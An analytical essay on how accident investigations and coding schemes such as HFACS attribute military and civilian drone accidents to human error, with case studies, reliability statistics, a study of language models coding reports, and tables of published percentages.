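After a US Airways airliner lost thrust in both engines over New York in 2009 and its captain landed on the Hudson River, the NTSB used simulators to test whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. Pilots who turned towards a runway immediately after the bird strike landed safely in 8 of 15 runs. In another run, the investigators allowed 35 seconds to recognise the problem and choose a course of action, and the aircraft crashed. If they had looked only at the first 15 runs, they might have decided that the captain gave up a reachable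 runway.

A similar test helped the crew of a Reaper whose engine stopped near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in November 2015 after a compressor bearing failed. The crew had missed the high oil pressure that came with the failing bearing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that crews who recreated the conditions for the investigation also missed the warning signs, and that the investigation report blamed the lack of an audible warning. The test crews presumably expected something to go wrong, so their failure to notice the signs is good evidence that the display was at fault, though the magazine does not say how many crews took part.

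Such tests are expensive, so nobody is likely to run one for a cheap drone. The judgement then depends on what the investigator, sitting at a desk with the complete log, thinks a good operator would have noticed.

### Judging with the outcome known

The complete log is part of the problem, because an investigator who knows that the oil pressure led to a crash sees it as a warning, while the crew saw one number among many. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, and those he told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but the reported outcome still influenced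 them.

Outcome bias is related, but it affects how people judge a decision's quality rather than its probability of success. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, had students rate the thinking behind medical decisions. In one case, a surgeon recommended a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision lower if the patient died than if he lived, although the surgeon had the same information either way.

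Experts do this too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge whether the care in 21 real cases had been appropriate. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. Of the three studies, this one is closest to an accident investigation, because the anaesthetists judged members of their own profession against a standard of competence.

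None of these experiments tested accident boards, whose members work for months, argue among themselves and have instrument data. These differences may reduce the bias, but they may not remove it. A detailed log may make hindsight bias worse, because it lets investigators pick out the one reading that mattered. A board could guard against this by showing uninvolved pilots the data only up to the last moment when intervention could have helped, and asking them what they would do next.

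Hindsight also affects judgements about managers and designers. Once two levers have caused a crash, it seems obvious that somebody should have put a guard on one of them.

### Where the search stops

Any accident has many causes without which it would not have happened. The August 2025 Reaper came down because its engine had no fuel. The engine had no fuel because a valve closed, and the valve closed, probably, because a wire had chafed. The board could have gone on. Honeywell's standard inspection does not involve taking the top cover off the fuel control unit, so its staff would not have seen a damaged wire inside. The Air Force also requires no check flight after a Reaper gets a new engine, unlike most aircraft types. The board recorded both facts and named only the wire as the cause. (A short check flight would probably not have helped, since the engine ran normally for 18 hours and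 40 minutes before it failed.)

In *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why accident investigations stop where they do. Investigators work backwards from the damage until the evidence runs out, or until they reach something abnormal but familiar enough to serve as an explanation, or something they know how to fix. An operator's mistake often meets all three conditions. A log may show which lever the pilot moved but not why, pilot mistakes are familiar, and more training is a known remedy.

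Where an investigation stops also depends on its purpose. Rasmussen pointed out that an investigator who wants to assign responsibility will look for a person who made an error while in control of their own actions. An investigator who wants to improve the system will look for whatever is easiest to change, which may be a warning light unrelated to who was responsible. The two could stop at different points in the same accident without either being wrong.

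After a drone and a helicopter collided during the filming of a race, the NTSB noted that the organisers could have set separate operating areas, used observers or agreed when a pilot should break off. It wrote that the remote pilot was also responsible for understanding the risks. In its statement of probable cause, it cited his failure to give way to the helicopter but not the missing rules for the event, although a rule would probably protect future races better than a warning to one pilot.

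Investigators may well be right to name the operator's decision as the best explanation if the procedure was clear, the warning was visible and there was time to act. One NTSB report describes a drone pilot who had full control throughout his flight around a hot-air balloon. His app repeatedly warned him that it was losing track of its target and avoiding an obstacle, but he kept flying close to the balloon. The report also mentions that he did not know the rule to give way, and one can still ask why. But a better console would have changed little, because he ignored the warnings he did get.

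If every search for causes has to continue up to the organisation, it ends with managers, who, like the operators, had limited time and information. Blaming managers without asking what they could have known repeats the mistake of judging operators that way.

### Nogales, 2006

Two groups analysed the same border-patrol accident but ended their search for causes at different points. In April 2006 a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was on a night flight near Nogales, Arizona. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from one of two nearly identical consoles, while a CBP agent operated the camera from the other.

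Carrigan, Long and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, an analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describe how the aircraft came down:

1. The pilot's screen locked up, as the two consoles had done 16 times in the previous five months.
2. He transferred control to the camera operator's console without going through the checklist, which required him to match the levers first.
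3. The condition lever on that console was in its middle position. For the camera, this locked the iris. For the aircraft, it shut off the fuel.
4. The engine stopped, and the aircraft switched off its satellite link to save the battery.
5. The automatic system for restarting the engine needed the satellite link, so it could not work.
6. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height and shut down the ground transmitter. He expected the aircraft to climb and circle on a pre-programmed route, as it would have done with a running engine.

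The NTSB named two causes: the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control station. CBP had allowed the pilot to fly only with an instructor present, because he still had 5 of his 32 required training events to complete. The NTSB listed the repeated lockups, inadequate maintenance and CBP's weak oversight of the programme as contributing factors.

Carrigan and colleagues blamed the organisations more heavily. They cited the lack of any simulator training, a confusing system for approving pilots, complacency about training and maintenance, and a restart system that nobody had analysed properly. They noted that the pilot had done most of his unmanned flying on the older Predator A, whose condition levers did not need to match. They recommended a warning and a lock that would prevent a transfer while the levers do not match, which would stop the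 accident even if another pilot forgot the checklist.

Carrigan and colleagues' MIT analysis differs less from the NTSB's than they suggest. They took their facts about the accident from the report by the NTSB, which had already discussed the lever, the satellite link and CBP's oversight. They mainly changed the ranking of the causes. The NTSB put the skipped checklist first and the oversight below it, while the MIT group treated the skipped checklist as a likely result of bad design and management. The MIT group also showed some hindsight, for example in saying that an accident was only a matter of time. A reasonable manager who saw sixteen lockups in five months and no previous crash could equally have concluded that crews were coping.

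Both groups also thought that the instructor might have saved the aircraft. Carrigan and colleagues found this reasonable because he noticed the wrong lever position almost as soon as he arrived. But by then the pilot had phoned him and explained the situation, so he was looking for a mistake. An instructor who had been there all night might have been watching the blank screen like everybody else. But he would probably have insisted on the checklist, which is the stronger reason to call his absence a cause.

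Pilots aboard crewed aircraft can make mistakes with fuel controls, as operators at remote consoles can. Scanlon (2026), in *Pilot shut off fuel supply, leading to October 2025 Skyraider II crash*, reports that a student pilot reached for the wrong fuel control and had to crash-land.

### Orlando, 2024

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements was flying a show of 500 small drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Soon after take-off, drones collided and fell, and one struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery. The NTSB published its final report in September 2026.

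One pilot was responsible for the whole swarm, under supervisory control. The drones flew programmed paths, so he influenced the flight mainly before it began. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a broadcaster's account of the final report, lists what went wrong in the setup. The show's centre was 5 metres out of place, and its heading was off by about 7 degrees. Together, these errors moved the show about 18 metres closer to the audience. The small heading error had a large effect at the edge, because a rotation of 7 degrees shifts a point 100 metres from the centre by 12 metres.

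The pilot's laptop also had an old setting for the geofence, the virtual boundary meant to contain the drones. Twelve days earlier the company had cut the permitted margin from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot had not updated the laptop. When he adjusted the show's centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The NTSB named his failure to place the centre correctly over the launch site as the probable cause. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the settings.

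FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the pilot lost control of 43 drones and let the others continue after the collisions. The numbers of recovered and missing drones add up to 48, so the true total may be a little higher. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, he judged it safest for the audience to let the remaining drones finish, because pausing the show took several steps and he would then have had to recover hundreds of drones from the air across one another's flight paths.

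That decision probably made no difference to the boy. The drone that hit him was in the air for less than a minute and fell from about 138 feet, which takes about three seconds in free fall. The last realistic chance to protect him during the flight came earlier, when the drones failed to rise in even layers. The preliminary report does not record who noticed this or how quickly, so it is unclear whether an immediate abort would have helped. An abort might also have caused collisions.

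The decision looks wise because the remaining drones landed without further incident. If another had fallen into the crowd, investigators might have cited the same decision in the probable cause. Judging it fairly requires estimates of how likely the other drones were to fail and how dangerous a pause would have been. A simulation of the show could provide both.

It is much easier to judge whether the pilot could have corrected the mistakes made before take-off. He had time, a procedure and experience from about 300 earlier shows, and he told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have been enough. Sky Elements agreed that its crew had not followed its procedures that night. It seems fair to name his act in the findings. But he was troubleshooting minutes before a public show, after five drones had not accepted their launch data, and nobody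 else had to check his work. Sky Elements has since required two certified pilots at each show, signed checklists, independent verification and locked settings. These changes address the lack of safeguards that allowed one person's typing error to endanger the audience.

Most of the evidence came through Sky Elements. The NTSB did not travel to the scene, and the company recovered 42 of the drones and sent in their memory cards. This arrangement is common for small drones, and the logs did reveal errors that embarrassed the company. But investigators learned about the site and the setup mostly from a company with a stake in the findings.

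### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a pattern in which people blame an accident with an automated system on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. The term compares the person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

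On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with a human monitor in the driver's seat. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. The monitor had been watching a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

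In its 2019 report, the NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision. A rough calculation supports this. At 20 metres a second, the car covered about 112 metres in the 5.6 seconds between the sensors detecting the pedestrian and the impact. With the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and hard braking, an operator would need about 83 metres to stop. The operator could therefore have spotted the pedestrian in the dark up to about one and a half seconds, or 29 metres, later than the sensors did and still have stopped in time.

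The NTSB's probable cause was the monitor's failure to watch the road because of her phone. The same statement also lists Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, its ineffective oversight of its monitors and its failure to guard against their growing complacency, and traces all three to a poor safety culture. It also lists Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Without these further findings, the report would have been a textbook case of a moral crumple zone. According to the report, Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two people to one and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the crash the last link in a long chain of decisions by the organisation.

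Elish's idea therefore only partly fits the NTSB's report. The monitor had control, since she could have braked, and the investigators did not shield the company from blame. But they put her act first and Uber's decisions second, even though Uber had given one person the job of watching a system that almost always works, which people do badly.

The idea fits the criminal case better. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The monitor was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years of supervised probation.

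## How accident reports are coded, and how far coders agree

Each investigation report describes one accident, so to produce a percentage, researchers read many reports and sort them into categories, which they call coding. The coder adds a second judgement to the investigators' own by deciding whether a report describes a human contribution and, if so, what kind. Most coders never see the wreckage or speak to the crew, and some work only from a summary. Nullmeyer and colleagues noted in 2007 that analysts had attributed mishaps of the same type of drone to different causes.

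### The four levels of HFACS

Many studies of military drones use HFACS, which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed from an idea of the psychologist James Reason. Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Oncu and Yildiz (2014), in *An analysis of human causal factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) accidents*, describe the version that the US Defense Department issued in 2005. It has four levels:

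- **Unsafe acts** are what the operator did or failed to do. They include errors, such as forgetting a checklist item, choosing badly or misjudging an altitude, and violations, which are deliberate.
- **Preconditions** are the circumstances that made the act more likely, such as bad weather, a confusing display, tiredness or poor teamwork.
- **Supervision** covers superiors who trained a crew badly, planned an unsuitable mission, left a known problem uncorrected or broke the rules themselves.
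- **Organisational influences** come from higher up, and include budgets, purchasing, written procedures and culture.

The levels are divided into 19 categories, and the categories into detailed codes. In the code AE202, for example, "AE" means that the act was an error, the first 2 means that it was a poor judgement or decision, and the last two digits mean that tasks were put in the wrong order. Two coders can therefore agree on the level but choose different categories, or agree on the category but choose different codes.

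The categories also change between versions. Some early drone studies used 17 categories. *UAV Accident Forensics via HFACS-LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses version 8.0, which has 18 and no longer lists misperception as a separate kind of unsafe act. A researcher who compares old and new studies could mistake that change for an improvement in operators' perception.

### A Predator crash, level by level

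On the night of 17 May 2011, a Predator was returning early to Djibouti with a slow oil leak. Low cloud and humid air obscured the infrared pictures that the crew needed to find the runway. An error in the navigation system's altitude had put the aircraft on a glide path about 420 feet too low, over ground that rises west of the airport. The pilot broke off the approach 20 feet above the ground, about 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, which was too late to prevent a crash.

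Oncu and Yildiz coded the investigation's human-related findings before looking at the investigators' codes. The table gives one finding at each level, with the code both chose.

| Level | Finding | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The sensor operator recalibrated the infrared camera during the descent, once at just over 600 feet, which left him without a picture for up to 40 seconds | AE202, task misprioritisation |
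| Preconditions | Cloud, humidity and darkness made the infrared picture unclear | PE102, vision restricted by weather |
| Supervision | Pilots normally trained for flight in cloud under simulated conditions | SI003, local training |
| Organisational influences | The airport's air traffic controllers had given wrong altimeter settings in the past | OR008, informational resources |

This crash would count in a study of unsafe acts because of the recalibration, and in a study of organisations because of the altimeter settings. The codes do not show which mattered more. The investigators gave a human-factors code to the altimeter settings but not to the navigation error, although the altimeter read only about 50 feet too high after the crash and the navigation system was off by 420 feet.

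Oncu and Yildiz found a human factor in the navigation error, although the other team recorded none from the same finding. At about 8,000 feet the pilot compared three altitude readings and believed they matched within 100 feet. Data recovered later showed that the navigation system's reading was 420 feet above one of the others and 820 feet above the other. Oncu and Yildiz inferred that the pilot had seen what he expected to see, and coded the error as expectancy.

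### The rules of the 2005 study

Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2005), in *U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mishaps*, used HFACS to get their figure of 60 percent for human factors. Two raters coded each mishap independently and settled their differences by consensus. They used only the causes in the original report and reasonable inferences from them, and did not code purely mechanical mishaps.

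Limiting coders to the reported causes stops them from inventing new ones, but it means they repeat the investigators' mistakes, including any due to hindsight. Coders may also disagree about which inferences are "reasonable inferences". Oncu and Yildiz evidently thought it reasonable to infer what the Djibouti pilot had expected to see, while the investigators drew no such conclusion.

Whether a mishap is coded as purely mechanical also depends on how far the investigators traced its causes. HFACS has a code for poor purchasing and design, but a coder probably won't use it if the investigators reported only that an oil hose failed.

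Under the rule that matters most for operators, the raters counted a mishap as human error if an engine failed within gliding distance of a runway and the crew responded late or wrongly. They did this even when the crew had not caused the engine failure, because the crew's attempt to save the aircraft had failed.

A later crash illustrates the choice. In January 2012 a Predator lost engine coolant over Afghanistan, and its crew headed for Kandahar. According to the investigation that Oncu and Yildiz reproduce, a second crew at Kandahar, preparing to receive the aircraft, rushed the setup, left a transmitter switched on and unknowingly took control. The aircraft flew a full circle, lost about 1,200 feet and could no longer reach the runway safely.

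The investigation board named the loss of coolant as the cause. It listed the accidental takeover as a significant contributing factor, along with a maintenance inspection that had missed the damaged coolant line. Two coders could read this report correctly and still classify the accident differently. One who counts only the cause would record a mechanical failure, while one who applies the gliding-distance rule would record human error, because the runway was within reach until the second crew's mistake. The board also applied a lower standard of proof to the contributing factors than to the cause, so a study that counts both mixes findings of different certainty.

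For the same set of accidents, the rule can considerably change the percentage attributed to human error. Suppose that 40 of 100 mishaps begin with a crew's mistake and 60 with an engine failure, and that 20 of the engine failures happen within gliding distance of a runway. If the raters judge the crew's response late or wrong in 15 of those 20, the human-error share rises from 40 to 55 percent. If they allow crews a few more seconds and find fault in only 5, the share is 45 percent.

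The rule is reasonable for a study of training, because better practice might save some of those aircraft. But the resulting percentage includes accidents that operators only failed to prevent, so it is not the share of accidents they started.

Later writers can also unintentionally describe the figure too narrowly. *UAV Accident Forensics via HFACS-LLM Reasoning* describes the 60 percent as mishaps with at least one unsafe act by a remote pilot or supervisor, but the figure covers human factors at all four HFACS levels.

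### Percentage agreement and kappa

When coders work independently, researchers can measure how often they agree. Suppose two coders read 100 reports and decide whether each accident involved human factors:

| | Coder B says yes | Coder B says no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A says yes** | 80 | 8 |
| **Coder A says no** | 7 | 5 |

The two coders agree on 85 of the 100 reports, so their percentage agreement is 85. But coder A says yes to 88 percent of the reports and coder B to 87 percent, so they would agree on most reports by chance. If each coder answered at random at those rates, both would say yes to 76.56 percent of the reports (0.88 × 0.87) and no to 1.56 percent (0.12 × 0.13). Chance agreement is therefore 78.12 percent.

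Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two coders achieved less than a third of the possible improvement over chance. If they had both said yes to 43 reports and no to 42, with the same 8 and 7 disagreements, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa would have been 0.70.

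Some researchers object to kappa for this reason. They argue that coders don't answer at random, and that the same number of disagreements shouldn't give a much lower value just because most accidents involve human factors. But the low value does reflect a real weakness in the coding. The coders agreed on only 5 of the 20 accidents that at least one of them thought involved no human factors, so a researcher studying purely mechanical accidents would get a very different list from each coder.

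The disagreements affect the overall percentage much less, because they nearly cancel out. Coder A's codes give a share of 88 percent and coder B's give 87 percent. If the two resolved their disagreements by discussion, the published figure could be anywhere from 80 to 95 percent, depending on who gave way in each case.

### What the reliability studies found

Researchers also disagree about how high kappa should be. A value of 0.31 is "fair" on a widely used scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, but "poor" on another common scale, from the statistician Joseph Fleiss, which gives that label to anything below 0.40. Landis and Koch admitted that their dividing lines were arbitrary.

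Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), reviewed 14 peer-reviewed papers from 2001 to 2014. Most reported acceptable agreement, both between coders and when the same coder repeated the work. Agreement was higher when coders had more training, samples were larger and researchers kept close to the original framework. Wiegmann and Shappell devised HFACS and so have an interest in the result, but the finding about training is plausible regardless.

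*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* found low consensus on the HFACS categories in both groups it tested in a small military air traffic control organisation, one of controllers and one of human-factors specialists. The specialists presumably knew the psychological terms and the controllers knew the work, so neither kind of expertise was enough to produce agreement. This need not contradict the review by Cohen and colleagues, since a research team can spend weeks training its coders, which a small unit usually can't do.

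Agreement also depends on the material coders receive. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day HFACS courses. Each classified 95 causal factors from real cases, five for each of the 19 categories. This is a good test of whether people can sort factors into categories, but coding a whole report is harder because coders must first find the factors. Two people who would put a sentence in the same category may disagree about whether it describes a cause.

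*An Attribute Agreement Method for HFACS Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (Cotter and Yesilbas, 2018) describes coding that is more like the work behind published percentages. Three instructor pilots learned the definitions, passed a test round and then coded 347 US Air Force reports on Class A accidents from 2000 to 2013. All three agreed on 72 percent of the judgements in the test round, but on only 53 percent in a random sample of the 347 reports. Individual pilots matched their own earlier answers in 79 to 93 percent of cases, so some of the disagreement came from individual inconsistency.

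The 53 percent figure understates agreement a little, because it counts a judgement as disagreement even if only one of the three people dissented. If every judgement was a yes or no, the average pair must have agreed at least 69 percent of the time. Cotter and Yesilbas found the figure consistent with earlier studies and still thought the method could improve reliability.

Oncu and Yildiz compared their codes with the investigators' on 20 findings from three crashes of Predator unmanned aircraft, including those at Djibouti and Kandahar. The codes were identical for 9 findings, overlapped for 6, and had nothing in common for 5. Agreement was much better on the four broad levels, with at least one level shared for 18 of the 20 findings.

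Oncu and Yildiz also used more codes than the investigators for the same three crashes, 26 compared with 20. A researcher who counts causal factors rather than accidents would therefore find 30 percent more human factors in Oncu and Yildiz's coding.

Oncu and Yildiz attribute the differences to their lack of training in HFACS and to overlap between some codes. For example, the definition of complacency mentions an attitude of overconfidence, which has its own code. Three crashes are too few for a general estimate of agreement. All three would count as involving human factors under either set of codes, but Oncu and Yildiz had chosen cases with several human-related findings, so the comparison provides little evidence of how often coders would disagree about whether a crash involved human factors.

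### How miscoding moves a percentage

Coders can agree perfectly and both be wrong. The effect on a published share depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the fraction of true human-factors accidents that the coder recognises, and specificity is the fraction of other accidents that the coder correctly leaves out. The share that the coder observes is

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

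Suppose that 30 of 100 accidents really involved human factors, and that a coder has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The coder finds 27 of the 30 but wrongly adds 14 of the other 70. The published share is therefore 41 percent, and about a third of the accidents counted did not involve human factors.

A stricter coder makes different mistakes, so the table compares the first coder with one who has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95.

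| True share | Lenient coder observes | Strict coder observes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 41% | 24.5% |
| 60% | 62% | 44% |
| 80% | 76% | 57% |

If the true share is 30 percent, the two coders' published figures for the same accidents would differ by 16.5 percentage points. Both coders also make real differences between fleets look smaller. If the true share is 10 percent in one fleet and 80 percent in another, the lenient coder would find a gap of 49 points instead of 70.

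Broad schemes such as HFACS make false positives more likely, because one code in any category is enough to count an accident. Suppose a coder wrongly marks each category in 2 percent of reports, and mistakes in different categories are unrelated. With 19 categories, the chance of at least one false code in a report is 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or about 32 percent, so the coder's specificity for the whole accident would be about 0.68. In practice the mistakes are probably related, which would bring specificity closer to 0.98.

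If researchers knew both rates, they could work backwards from the observed share to the true one:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first coder, this gives (0.41 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 30 percent. But agreement studies don't supply these rates, because they compare coders with each other or with a panel. To measure them, researchers would need reports on accidents whose causes they already knew, such as simulator crashes in which they had planted the faults.

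### Coding by language models

Coding by hand is slow, so some researchers have tried language models. *UAV Accident Forensics via HFACS-LLM Reasoning*, published in October 2025 by researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia, tested seven models on drone reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs to collect voluntary accounts of things that went wrong. The researchers collected 586 reports and selected 200, favouring complete and clear ones. Each model had to decide which of 18 HFACS categories applied to each report, a total of 3,600 judgements per model.

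The researchers scored the models' answers against reference labels. Precision is the share of the categories a model picked that also appear in the labels, and recall is the share of the labelled categories that the model picked. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all categories. The study reports macro-F1 scores from 0.58 to 0.76, with GPT-4o-mini the highest. But the category scores listed for that model average 0.705, so the 0.76 may be a pooled score, in which common categories count for more.

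A model with a high F1 score can still misestimate how common a type of error is. Of the 200 reports, 123 (61.5 percent) were labeled as involving a skill-based error. The precision and recall figures imply that GPT-4o-mini found such errors in 176 reports (88 percent) and GPT-4o in 60 (30 percent). GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1 of the seven models in this category, yet it would have overstated the share by 26.5 percentage points.

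Accuracy can also mislead when a category is rare. Only 12 reports carry the label for a deliberate breach by a supervisor. GPT-4o-mini was right about this category 92 percent of the time, but a model that never assigned it would have been right 94 percent of the time.

The models were also worse at recognising causes further from the operator. More than a third of the factors that GPT-4o missed were organisational. In one report, a pilot had let an unqualified person sit in the pilot's seat. GPT-4o identified the failure of supervision but missed the labelled organisational causes. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o would tend to undercount latent failures and make operators look more responsible than they were.

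The value of these scores depends on how the reference labels were made, and the study gives two accounts. In one passage, five experts coded every report independently, agreed more than 85 percent of the time, and settled the rest in meetings. In another, experts checked labels produced by another language model, GPT-4.1-mini. Experts checking a model's output may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves, so labels made this way may favour models whose output resembles GPT-4.1-mini's.

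The experts also had an advantage, because the study scored them against a consensus they had helped reach. Their average F1 on the ten categories for unsafe acts and preconditions was 0.728, compared with 0.669 for GPT-5-mini, the best of the three models in that comparison. GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the three, averaged 0.713 on the same categories. The gap is small and the origin of the labels is uncertain, so it is hard to say whether the experts or the models were better.

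One of GPT-4o's supposed mistakes suggests that the labels need checking. A drone pilot had filed a notice of his flights but forgot to phone the control tower before each one. GPT-4o called this a skill-based error. The study marked that answer wrong because the label classed it as an error of judgement and decision-making. But in the version of HFACS that Oncu and Yildiz describe, forgetting a step is a skill-based error, so GPT-4o's answer looks better than the label.

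Newer models may well match expert labels more closely, but closer agreement would not establish what caused an accident. The expert and the model read the same account, and neither can recover what its author left out or never knew. For example, if the pilot of the Reaper lost in August 2025 had written a report that evening, it could not have mentioned the chafed wire.

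## The published proportions for military unmanned aircraft

Researchers have calculated the share of US military drone accidents attributed to human factors about a dozen times since 1995, and their results range from 17 to 83 percent. Most of these figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the Navy stopped flying the Pioneer in 2002 and the Air Force retired the Predator in 2018.

The earliest counts, by Schmidt and Parker of the Naval Safety Center (1995) and by Seagle (1997), cover the Pioneer. Ferguson summarised both and coded the reports again in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Stochastic Modeling of Naval Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mishaps* (1999). Manning, Rash and colleagues did similar work for the Army in *The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents* (2004). In the same year, Rogers and colleagues searched Army and Air Force accidents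 for "human-systems issues", such as poor displays and weak teamwork. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (2021), an article by Koch, a warrant officer at the Army's safety centre, gives Army figures up to fiscal 2021.

| Study | Accidents from | Aircraft | Number | Classes | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Parker | 1986–1993 | Pioneer | 107 | – | Human error | About a third |
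| Seagle | 1986–1997 | Pioneer | 203 | A–C | Any human factor | 43% |
| Ferguson | 1993–1998 | Pioneer | 93 | A–C | Any human factor | 59% |
| Defense Department, 2003 | Before 2003 | Several types | – | – | Human error | 17% |
| Manning and colleagues | 1995–2003 | Army, all types | 56 | A–D | Human error, alone or with other causes | 32% |
| Rogers and colleagues | 1993–2003 | Army and Air Force | 48 | – | Human-systems issues | About two-thirds |
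| Williams | 1986–2002 | Pioneer | 239 | A–C | Human factors without maintenance | 28% |
| Williams | 1989–2004 | Hunter | 32 | All recorded | Same | 47% |
| Williams | 1989–2004 | Shadow | 24 | All recorded | Same | 21% |
| Williams | 1999–2003 | Predator | 12 | A | Same | 67% |
| Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable | 1994–2003 | All services | 221 | A and lower | Human factors in operations | 60% |
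| Nullmeyer and colleagues | 1997–2003 | Predator | 15 | A | Operator error | 40% |
| Nullmeyer and colleagues | 2004–2006 | Predator | 15 | A | Operator error | 73% |
| Nullmeyer, in Air & Space Forces Magazine | "Recent" | Predator | – | – | Human error | 83% |
| Taranto | 2006–2011 | Predator and Reaper | 149 | A–C | Human error | 59% |
| Feltman and colleagues | 2011–2015 | Army, all types | 288 | A–D | Human error as a contributor | 24% |
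| Koch | 2016–2018 | Shadow | – | – | Human error | 17% |
| Koch | 2019–2021 | Shadow | – | – | Human error | 40% |
| Koch | 2017–2021 | Gray Eagle | – | A–C | Human error | 41% |

Many of the years are fiscal years, which begin in October of the year before.

The first row is uncertain because accounts of Schmidt and Parker's study disagree. Ferguson reports 107 mishaps, nearly a third of them due to human error, but his summary says that Schmidt and Parker traced half to human factors. Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable cite the study as covering 170 mishaps, more than half of them involving human factors. The figure of nearly a third probably comes from a chart that Ferguson reproduces, in which launch errors make up 10 percent of mishaps and landing errors 22 percent. The chart lists engine, electrical and mechanical failures separately, so the figure would leave out any human contribution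 to those failures.

### One set of accidents, four answers

The 221 mishaps in the study by Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable can produce four different percentages, depending on what one counts.

| Mishaps with | Number | Share of 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human cause, including maintenance | 151 | 68% |
| A human cause in operations | 133 | 60% |
| An unsafe act | 84 | 38% |
| Human causes and no others | 53 | 24% |

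The published 60 percent is the second of these. The first also counts 18 mishaps in which maintenance was the only human contribution. The third comes closest to measuring operator error. It is the sum of a table of acts, so it is slightly too high if any mishap appears in that table twice.

The second and third answers differ by 49 mishaps, more than a third of the 133 human-factors mishaps. In these 49, the coders found something wrong with the conditions, supervision or organisation, but no unsafe act. The 60 percent is therefore well above the share of mishaps with an operator error.

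Which of the four figures is correct depends on its purpose. A training officer deciding what to practise in a simulator needs the 84, because better flying could have prevented some of those mishaps. The 133 matter more to someone revising procedures or buying control stations. The 53 are useful mainly as a minimum, since they leave out every accident that involved both a mechanical failure and a human mistake.

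In the Army data of Manning and colleagues, the proportion also depends on how accidents are counted. Human error contributed to 18 of the 56 accidents (32 percent), but only 11 (20 percent) involved an unsafe act, and human error was the sole cause of only 6 (11 percent). Another 17 accidents had no determined cause, in some cases years after the crash. Without those 17, human error contributed to 18 of 39 accidents, or 46 percent. If all 17 involved human error, the share of all 56 would be 63 percent.

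Manning and colleagues also report that unsafe acts or individual failures were present in about 61 percent of accidents. That percentage covers only the 18 accidents with human error, so reading it as a share of all 56 makes the proportion about three times too high.

A similar recount is possible for Feltman and colleagues, whose 69 human-error accidents include 10 due to maintenance mistakes and 7 due to fuelling mistakes. Without these 17, the human-error share of all 288 accidents falls from 24 to 18 percent. Army investigators were certain that an individual had failed in 34 of the 69, or 12 percent of all accidents. Those individuals include mechanics and fuellers, so the share for operators must be lower.

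### The Pioneer, counted five ways

The Pioneer studies can help explain why figures differ, because they cover the same type of aircraft in overlapping years. Williams's share is 28 percent, Seagle's is 43 percent, and Ferguson's is 59 percent. For the Navy and Marine Corps, whose main drone was the Pioneer, Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable found human factors in 79 of 127 mishaps, or 62 percent.

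Williams counted 68 human-factors accidents and Seagle counted 88, although Williams's list runs from 1986 to 2002 and covers all of Seagle's years plus about five more. The difference in periods therefore cannot explain the gap. Unless Williams's list was incomplete, he must have left out of his count at least 20 accidents that Seagle included. His separate maintenance category held only 5 accidents, so it can account for only some of these.

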